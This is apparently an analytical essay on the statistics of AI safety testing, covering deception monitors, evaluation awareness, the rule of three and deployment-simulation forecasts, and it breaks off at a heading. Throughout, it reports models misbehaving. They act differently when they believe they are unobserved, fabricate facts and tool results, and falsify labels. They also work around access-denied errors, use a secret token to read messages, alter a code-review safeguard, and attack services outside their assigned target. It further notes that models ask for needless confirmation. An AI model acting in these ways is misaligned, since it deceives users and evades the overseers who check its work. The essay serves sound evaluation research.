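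The monitor flagged 180 of 102,443 responses. In 91 of them, the model withheld information because of a policy it had imagined. In another 43, it made something up and its reasoning suggested that it knew it was doing so. The remaining 46 were relatively harmless. OpenAI did not regard its own example of an imagined policy as deception "per se", so a strict definition might count only the 43 fabrications, or 0.04% of all responses.

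OpenAI had checked the monitor on a small set of deceptive and honest o1-preview responses, and it classified 92% of them correctly. On the synthetic prompts, its false-alarm rate would be only about 0.18% even if all 180 flags were mistakes. The 8% error rate on the small set therefore can't be used as the false-alarm rate on these prompts, where it would have produced about 8,200 false alarms, 45 times the number of flags the monitor raised.

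The 8% of errors in the small set must therefore have a different explanation. They may have been mostly deceptive responses that the monitor missed, or the honest responses in that set may have been unusually hard to judge. OpenAI did not publish the number of each kind of response or each kind of error.

Without those numbers, the true rate of deception remains unknown. Let f be the share of responses that the monitor flags, d the share that are really deceptive, s the share of deceptive responses that it catches, and a the share of honest responses that it flags by mistake. Then:

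f = s × d + a × (1 − d), which gives d = (f − a) / (s − a)

OpenAI reported only f. Suppose the monitor made no false alarms in the small set. If half of the responses in that set were deceptive, 92% accuracy means the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive ones. If only a tenth were deceptive, it caught 20%. The table applies these two values to the synthetic prompts, with different assumptions about false alarms.

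| False-alarm rate (a) | Share of deception caught (s) | True rate of deception (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 0.21% |
| 0 | 20% | 0.88% |
| 0.10% | 84% | 0.09% |
| 0.10% | 20% | 0.38% |
| 0.176% | Either | 0 |

All five rows are consistent with the 180 flags. To narrow the range, someone could check the flagged responses by hand to count the false alarms, then check a random sample of the rest to estimate how many the monitor missed. At these rates, that sample would need thousands of responses.

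Even a perfect monitor would have measured the rate only on OpenAI's synthetic prompts. The model knowingly made things up mostly when asked for references it had no way to look up. The rate therefore depends on how many such requests the prompts contained, and could be quite different in a product with web search.

### Hard prompts from real conversations

Tests built from real conversations can still differ from ordinary use if the developer selects difficult ones. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks use conversations representative of challenging examples from production data, and they come with the caveat that Astra's error rates don't represent average traffic. OpenAI introduced them because recent models had scored so close to the maximum on its older tests that those tests could no longer show progress.

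OpenAI's test of factual errors uses conversations in which users had reported a mistake by an earlier model. The company expects error rates on these to be much higher than in ordinary use. It gives a similar warning about its tests for users under 18, which also concentrate on difficult and unusual cases.

Testing hard cases helps reveal rare failures that a random sample could miss. If a model fails in one conversation out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will probably contain no failures, and two models could both get a perfect score even if one failed ten times as often as the other. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, says that random tests may contain too few hazards, while heavy oversampling makes hazards look more common than they are.

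Developers usually say that hard test sets are for comparing models, but a set built from one model's failures can bias that comparison too. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail in 1% of conversations, but never in the same ones. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 100%, even though neither is safer. Real models share many weaknesses and don't always fail when given the same input again, so the bias would be smaller, but it would still favour the new model.

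Attacker models wrote OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on this set are expected and don't represent performance on real traffic. Astra's advantage here is partly due to how OpenAI built the set. OpenAI's multi-turn tests are a fairer comparison because the attacker adapts to each model, and Astra did better on those too.

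The factual tests have a milder version of the problem. OpenAI found that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to repeat errors that users had reported. If Sol originally made some of those errors, the comparison was biased against it. Astra also did better on the other measure, whether a response contains any error at all, which is less vulnerable to this bias.

### Workplace tests with and without a confirmation policy

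OpenAI also tested its models as agents in realistic workplace software, including email, messaging and sales applications. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default. This policy is a set of instructions that tells the agent when to stop and ask the user for approval, for example before a purchase.

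| Outcome, as reported by OpenAI | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy removed more than half of Sol's bad outcomes but only about an eighth of Astra's, which fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so there may have been less for the policy to correct. OpenAI gives no confidence intervals for these figures, and Astra's drop could be chance.

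A safeguard's effect on one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another. The policy cut Sol's failures by 57%, and the same reduction would have brought Astra's down to about 1.5%, half the actual figure. The policy also reduced the ratio of Sol's rate of bad outcomes to Astra's from 5.5 to 2.7. The smaller ratio is more relevant to a customer who keeps the default settings.

The policy helped much more with transactions than with data leaks. A purchase is an obvious point at which to stop and ask for approval. But an instruction to seek approval won't help if the agent doesn't detect the risk, as may happen when it attaches the wrong file to an email.

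Turning on the default policy makes the test more like the product, but the tasks are still deliberately difficult, so Astra's 3.0% does not estimate how often it will cause trouble in an ordinary office. The policy also depends on the user reading each request before approving it, which people may stop doing after many requests.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo's o1 tests also examined whether the model would act differently when it thought someone was evaluating it. OpenAI reported that in 37% of scenarios, o1 pursued the developer's goal when it believed it was in an evaluation and its own goal when it believed it was in deployment with little oversight.

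Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluators call it verbalised when the model mentions it in its reasoning or answer. Difficult prompts usually make failures look too common, but evaluation awareness is harder to correct for because it can shift results in either direction. A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

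Researchers can use steering to find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. They find a pattern in the model's internal activity that is associated with tests, then strengthen or weaken it while the model works. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* applied this to several openly available models and found effects in both directions. Reducing test awareness raised the rate at which Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks in realistic scenarios from 20.1% to 41.8%, but lowered QwQ's rate from 36.2% to 28.8%. An ordinary safety test would therefore have underestimated harmful behaviour in Qwen3 and overestimated it in QwQ.

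Anthropic did a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's head Marius Hobbhahn described an example from that experiment in which weakening a pattern associated with fake or suspicious content reduced Sonnet's remarks about being in a test and increased its misaligned behaviour. He said one would expect this if the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

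Another possible explanation is that a model may also need its sense that something is suspicious to spot a scam or a malicious request, so weakening that sense could make the model easier to misuse whether or not it is being tested. Results for Claude Mythos Preview fit this explanation fairly well. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it more cooperative with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

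Other evidence is mixed too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Schoen and colleagues, who changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing remarks about evaluation in the models' reasoning, and Knecht and colleagues, who found that such edits had at most small effects on the answers of openly available models. Awareness of being evaluated clearly changes some models' behaviour in some tests, but this research has not produced a general correction factor.

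#### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

Many system cards report how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. These mentions are easy to count, but the count misses any awareness of testing that the model doesn't express.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the written answers of six openly available models with the models' internal states. They built a simple detector from pairs of prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. In every model, the detector distinguished real conversations from test questions better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model was aware of being evaluated, and the detector's readings were almost useless for predicting which answers did. Some of the detector's success may come from differences in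 subject and style, since questions from an honesty test don't read much like everyday chat.

Anthropic examined transcripts from its own models that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In some, the model behaved well and never mentioned being in an evaluation, but Anthropic found signs that it believed it was in one. In others, the model appeared to think that the environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway.

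The UK AI Security Institute measured how well models can recognise a test when asked to. It showed Claude Opus 5 pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one a synthetic copy. Guessing would pick out the real one 50% of the time. Anthropic reported in the model's card that Opus 5 did so 95% of the time, compared with 72% for the older Opus 4.7.

In UK AISI's main test, which checked whether Opus 5 would sabotage safety research, the model never sabotaged anything and mentioned that it might be in a test only 9.8% of the time. The institute credited its more realistic test environments for that low rate. But it could not be confident that good results would carry over to deployment, because the model might have recognised the test without mentioning it. The 95% shows only that such recognition is possible, since a model that can spot a fake when asked may not do so unprompted.

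#### What evaluators do with affected results

Anthropic declined to give full results for some tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage from the model's card quoted by Willison (2025). The test scenarios were meant to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic withheld the full results because Haiku had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, and the company did not trust its behaviour in them to represent what it would do in a real crisis. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment of a leading model's alignment for the same reason.

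Apollo published its results for Astra but told readers not to rely on them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, however, references to being evaluated appeared in 50.6% of Astra's samples at its highest reasoning setting. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that, with so much evaluation awareness and only three days of testing, the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

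The 50.6% figure can't be used to correct the score, because a model may recognise more tests than it mentions. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its test runs, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be half the rate in the runs it doesn't recognise. If it recognises 99% of them but mentions this in only half, the measured rate will be a hundredth of the rate in unrecognised runs. Discarding the runs in which it mentions a test would still leave the measured rate far too low in the second case.

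UK AISI had the opposite difficulty with Astra, which misbehaved while suspecting it was in a simulation. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation.

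If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, these results are much weaker evidence about what it would do on a real network. But UK AISI pointed out that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions. A model that attacks targets it identifies as simulated is therefore still dangerous if it can misidentify real ones.

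When a model reasons during a test about how it will be graded or monitored, OpenAI recommends treating that test much like one whose questions the model saw during training. It found significantly more of this reasoning in its test with planted targets, which Astra never attacked, than in its simulation of internal coding work. OpenAI warns in the card's summary that evaluation awareness limits what the alignment results can show. Its *Safety overview* (2026), a separate web page with almost the same summary, includes the claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol but omits this warning.

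### People using the model

Most tests also leave out the user. A medical benchmark might give the model a complete description of a patient and grade its reply, but in ordinary use a person decides what to mention and what to do with the answer.

Suppose a model gives the right advice for 90 of 100 patients when it has a full description of each one. In ordinary use, 40 of those patients leave out an important detail, and the model gives the right advice to only half of them. It still gives the right advice to 90% of the other 60, so 74 patients get the right advice in total. If a fifth of those 74 misunderstand or ignore it, about 59 of the 100 will seek the right care.

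These numbers are invented, but they show how a benchmark score of 90% could be correct while the result for patients is much worse. A better model might ask for the missing details, but patients would still have to understand its advice.

Developers can have another model play the user in a test. OpenAI does this in the mental health conversations in the Astra card and says they reflect real interactions better than its earlier fixed dialogues. Those simulated users are deliberately difficult, but they may not be confused or forgetful in the ways real people can be.

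Astra scored higher than Sol on HealthBench, which is some evidence that Astra writes better answers. But the benchmark doesn't measure whether a patient would understand those answers or seek the right care. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign real people to use either the model or their usual sources of advice, then compare what the two groups decide to do.

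## Estimating how often failures will occur in deployment

A developer can test a model on requests like those of its real users, find no failures, and still see thousands after release. How much a test with no failures rules out depends first on how many trials it included.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and a tester runs n independent trials. The probability that every trial succeeds is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject is the one for which:

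(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, as long as they have had more than 30 patients.

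| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the model could still fail about 3,000 times per million uses. In a product that handles 10 million requests a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day. A developer who wanted to claim fewer than one failure per million uses would need 3 million trials without a failure.

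A model that never fails would also pass all 1,000 trials, so the upper bound is not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the bound out of caution can backfire in later calculations. For example, if a developer tests one safeguard 100 times and another 10,000 times, and neither fails, the bounds make the first look a hundred times worse, even though the only real difference is the amount of testing.

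Drug regulators have run into this problem. They tell companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects reported only after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make a side effect that never appeared in the trials look more common than it is.

A test may also show no failures because the tester missed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that recorded no harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a grader catches only half of a model's failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n.

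### Real inputs and an unchanged model

The derivation assumes independent trials. A tester who sends the same 100 requests ten times each has run 1,000 trials, but if the model's failures depend mainly on the request, the test provides little more evidence than 100 independent trials would. The upper bound is then closer to 3% than to 0.3%.

It also assumes that the trials come from the kind of use the tester wants to predict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this point about programs that control aircraft, trains and industrial plants in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They argued that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and they knew of no way to calculate it for one environment from tests in another.

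Engineers can partly avoid this problem with physical structures. A beam that holds a heavy load will normally hold a lighter one, so a harsh test supports a claim about mild use. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software doesn't behave so smoothly, because it fails on particular combinations of events that may not look stressful. A language model that passes a thousand difficult tests could likewise fail on an ordinary request that resembles none of them.

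For a program that runs continuously, they counted hours instead of trials. If a tester starts with no relevant knowledge and sees no failure in t₀ hours, the probability that the program will run for another t hours without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000, and only a 10% chance of getting through the next 9,000. Civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A tester would need to observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds that the next billion would also be free of failures.

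Evidence from other sources, such as a good record with similar programs, can shorten the test. But if a tester wants a 50% chance of a million hours without failure and can test for only a thousand hours, nearly all of the confidence has to come from that other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone had evidence that strong for complex software.

The upper bound also applies only to the version tested. When a developer fixes a fault, the fix may introduce a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except by running the repaired program for a long time. The same should be true of language models, since further training can change a model's behaviour on requests unrelated to the original problem. If a model fails on its 900th trial, and the developer retrains it and runs another 100 trials without a failure, the new version has 100 clean trials, not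 999.

Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues, because common faults show up early and the ones left are rare and hard to find. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

### Astra and the planted targets

OpenAI reported a clean result of this kind for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI built the test after earlier models seriously misbehaved in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Difficult problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, were central to that incident.

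OpenAI took some of the hardest capture-the-flag challenges in ExploitGym and planted a second flag in a service outside the assigned target. Breaking into that service took effort, but only about as much as one of the easier ExploitGym challenges, so a model that kept failing at its assigned task had an incentive to cheat by attacking the service instead.

At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted service in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, though it solved the assigned problem legitimately in only 1.3% of runs. The launch announcement gives OpenAI's figure for Sol as 48%, perhaps because that figure covers other effort settings.

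OpenAI's description of the test doesn't include the number of runs, which a reader needs to apply the rule of three. But according to the card, Astra arguably tried to contact other AI agents in 0.2% of cases on the same test, and a figure that rounds to 0.2% requires about 400 runs or more. If the zero attacks were recorded in those same runs, the upper bound on Astra's attack rate is about 0.75% or lower.

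Even that bound applies only to this test. OpenAI says in the card that the zero "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in real use. It explains that the test covers only two planted services, during unusually difficult hacking challenges, and so provides limited evidence about other tasks.

Other results in the card support this caveat:

- Astra never tried to get around Auto-review, a second model in Codex that can block risky commands. But when the obstacle was a warning from the environment, such as an access-denied error, it looked for a way around in 19% of runs. Sol did so in 64%.
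- Astra did attack outside software projects in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges.
- In Apollo Research's data-labelling task, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs when the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015%. Its rate without that explanation, 0.17%, was eleven times as high as the bound.

Apollo's result is the clearest warning because the model and the task were the same. A different prompt raised the failure rate far above the maximum that 20,000 runs without a failure had suggested.

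### How deployment simulation works

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for testing an unreleased model on a sample of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with an already released model, removes identifying information, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
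2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't already tracking.
4. OpenAI fixes the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

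The last step separates this method from most of the tests in a system card. A forecast of 20 bad replies per 100,000 can turn out to be wrong about deployment, but a score on a set of hard prompts can't, because it isn't a prediction about deployment.

Using real conversations also makes the test harder for a model to recognise. Asked to pick out tests, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with nearly all conventional tests.

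The simulation covers only one reply from the new model. The earlier part of the conversation comes from the old model, and the user never reacts to the new model's reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the deployed reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, ranging from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. Their forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

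The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March, before release. After release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the results, but not entirely before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, calls the forecasts pre-registered without mentioning the revision.

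The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used scores on OpenAI's hard prompts, and the other assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the previous one.

#### Predicting the direction of change

The simulation did well at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. For the types of disallowed content that both the simulation and the hard prompts covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of these changes (92%), while the hard prompts did so for 7 (54%).

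Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts concerned extremism. No model failed any of the hard extremism prompts, so they predicted no change all three times, but the rate did change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. When small changes are also included, the totals are 20 and 16 out of 27. The simulation is still more accurate, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

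#### Predicting the rate

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts. For example, if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

But the study did not support the researchers' main hypothesis, that the simulation would predict more accurately than assuming no change. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many of these ways, so assuming no change was hard to beat.

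The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI argues that large changes matter most for a release decision. That's reasonable, but a developer can't know before release which rates will change.

In eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, the simulation predicted a large change, meaning a rate that differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The rate moved in the predicted direction in five of those cases and in the opposite direction in three. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts, with all rates per 100,000 replies.

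| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Knowingly presenting made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

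The forecast for tool results shows how valuable the method can be, because it correctly predicted a threefold increase that an assumption of no change would have missed. The forecast for made-up facts was a failure of similar importance, since it predicted that the rate would halve but the rate rose. The scoring method gave common behaviours more weight, so these two results almost cancelled out.

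The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. An estimate that assumed no change in the rate would have been off by a factor of only three. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

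#### Corrections to the study

The researchers later found a mistake in their estimates from the hard prompts, and correcting it made those estimates more accurate. The simulation was still more accurate for 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content, with a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers caution against treating this as a confirmed result, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. With the original forecasts from before release, the p-value was 0.13.

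They had also mistakenly recorded GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which favoured the simulation. They published the results from all three stages, which show that the comparison with hard prompts depends partly on the stage used. They found no significant support for the main hypothesis at any stage.

#### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers found that their automated auditor would have caught it before release if they had simulated that deployment. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

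For GPT-5.4, the auditor found no new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. The rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.0004% on the rate of any one new kind. The researchers used a more cautious threshold of about 0.003%, because they assumed the auditor might need ten examples to detect a pattern and allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour. The auditor could still have missed behaviour that it didn't classify as misconduct.

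### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product or because people's conversations change. To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The model and the source of the conversations were the same as in deployment, so any difference from the observed rates had to come from the environment. They then isolated the effect of changing the conversations by comparing those replies with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations.

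The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that sampled replies differently from the live product, and they say they have fixed this. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search or file request may return something different when the simulation repeats it.

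Changes in conversations mattered less, although the models in the study were fairly similar. A model with major new abilities could attract kinds of requests that no earlier conversation contains. Rates for the same model also varied from week to week, often by more than they differed between successive models. The researchers think using only the most recent conversations might help. Some of the weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the product after release.

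Comparing forecasts with outcomes can't reveal every mistake, because the same grader labels the replies used to calculate both. If the grader missed nine out of ten deceptive replies, the forecast and the observed rate would both be a tenth of the true rate and would still agree. The graders for deception and similar misconduct read the model's private reasoning, so they would become less reliable if future models stopped revealing their intentions there.

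Littlewood and Strigini (2011) described this kind of difficulty in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looked back at their earlier paper. They wrote that cheaper computing had made it possible to simulate far more tests, but that the main doubt then became whether the test environment and the method of judging results could be trusted.

#### Conversations that the study excluded

The researchers used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI employees, Codex, and everything developers send through the API. They also excluded conversations with attached files, which their software couldn't process.

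The results therefore describe a large part of ordinary ChatGPT use but not all use of the model. Businesses and developers often give models private data and access to other systems, so failures in their conversations could do more damage. People who choose a temporary chat may also ask about different things than they would in a regular chat. The study doesn't show whether misbehaviour is more or less common in the excluded conversations.

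### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers can't repeat this method with OpenAI's data because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

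Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. They used the logic of the rule of three to calculate that a failure that occurs in 0.003% of replies has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000.

Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on recent private data, but still useful. In the main study, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

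These averages obscure much larger errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll found that these errors were about 37 times as large as those for the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Such conversations give a model few chances to misuse a tool or misreport a long piece of work.

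The public data does let researchers compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating conversations in which a model might behave badly, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Both methods may be detecting the same common faults, such as inventing facts, in which case their agreement is weak evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. One of OpenAI's own models was also the judge, although replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed the ranking.

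### Astra on OpenAI's internal coding tasks

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent may run hundreds of commands in a single turn, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model imitate the tools. This simulator can see what happened in the original session, run code in a copy of the project, look up past tool results and read from some live services without changing them. In an experiment with GPT-5.5, a judge choosing between a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

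For the Astra card, OpenAI ran this kind of simulation on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra and Sol each continued the same tasks, and a monitor rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that appear to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

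| Monitor's rating | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| Level 3 or above | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) |
| Level 4 | 0 | 0 |

The difference at level 3 is too large to plausibly be due to sampling chance. Astra still did some worrying things. When asked to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another case, it changed a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code into the live product. The monitor also flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, even though Astra had fewer flags overall.

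Neither model received a level 4 flag. By the rule of three, the upper bound is about 55 such flags per million tasks of this kind. This bound applies only to what the monitor would flag, so it doesn't cover plans that the monitor can't recognise.

The simulation was also less realistic than the earlier one, as the judge mistook Astra's simulated sessions for real ones 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags.

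OpenAI warns that these results mainly describe its internal use of Astra and do not directly measure safety for outside customers, whose tasks are different. OpenAI's engineers work on the company's own code, under its own access rules, and may give clearer instructions than a customer who has never used a coding agent. Outside users also include people who want the model to cause harm. Astra may well misbehave about half as often as Sol in outside use too, but there is much less reason to expect its rate among customers to be 0.063%.

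### Failures too rare to sample

Deployment simulation can't measure a failure that doesn't appear in the sample. OpenAI says the lowest rate its experiments can measure is about one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a simulation of one million, but a popular product could produce it regularly.

One solution is to sample risky conversations more heavily, then weight the results by how common those conversations are in real use. Suppose that 1% of conversations involve a risky subject, and the developer simulates 100,000 of these and finds 10 failures. The failure rate within that group is 0.01%, which adds one failure per million conversations to the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this method as future work, but note that it could still miss failures that arise only when a model has abilities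 its predecessors lacked.

Another approach is to get more information from each test. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that it refuses once might produce a harmful answer in one attempt out of 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a request produces a harmful answer its elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer.

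A few requests usually account for most of the risk, so the researchers study how the highest probabilities grow as they test more requests. They convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let Q(n) be the score that only one request in n exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for large n, these scores often lie close to a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

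The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to a larger number of requests.

Suppose the riskiest request in a typical hundred has a 0.034% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in a typical thousand has a 1.8% chance. If the trend continues, the riskiest in 10,000 would have a 13.5% chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 a 37% chance. A tester who sent each of 1,000 requests once would probably see no harmful answers, and so no sign of the trend.

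Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among as many as 90,000 requests. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

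The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale, although many of the probabilities were tiny. They were much closer in a smaller experiment that counted harmful answers directly, and in tests of whether different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. The line depends on only ten scores, so an unusual test sample can shift it considerably.

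Small risks can also add up across many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the probability of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. The method can estimate both this combined probability and the risk from the worst request.

The experiments covered at most about a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. The researchers expect the line to hold for billions of requests but could not check this without generating that many. They also assume the test requests come from the same source as the later ones. A real attacker changes tactics when a prompt fails, so the forecast could be far too low even if the line fits the test data perfectly.

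## Whether readers take caveats in

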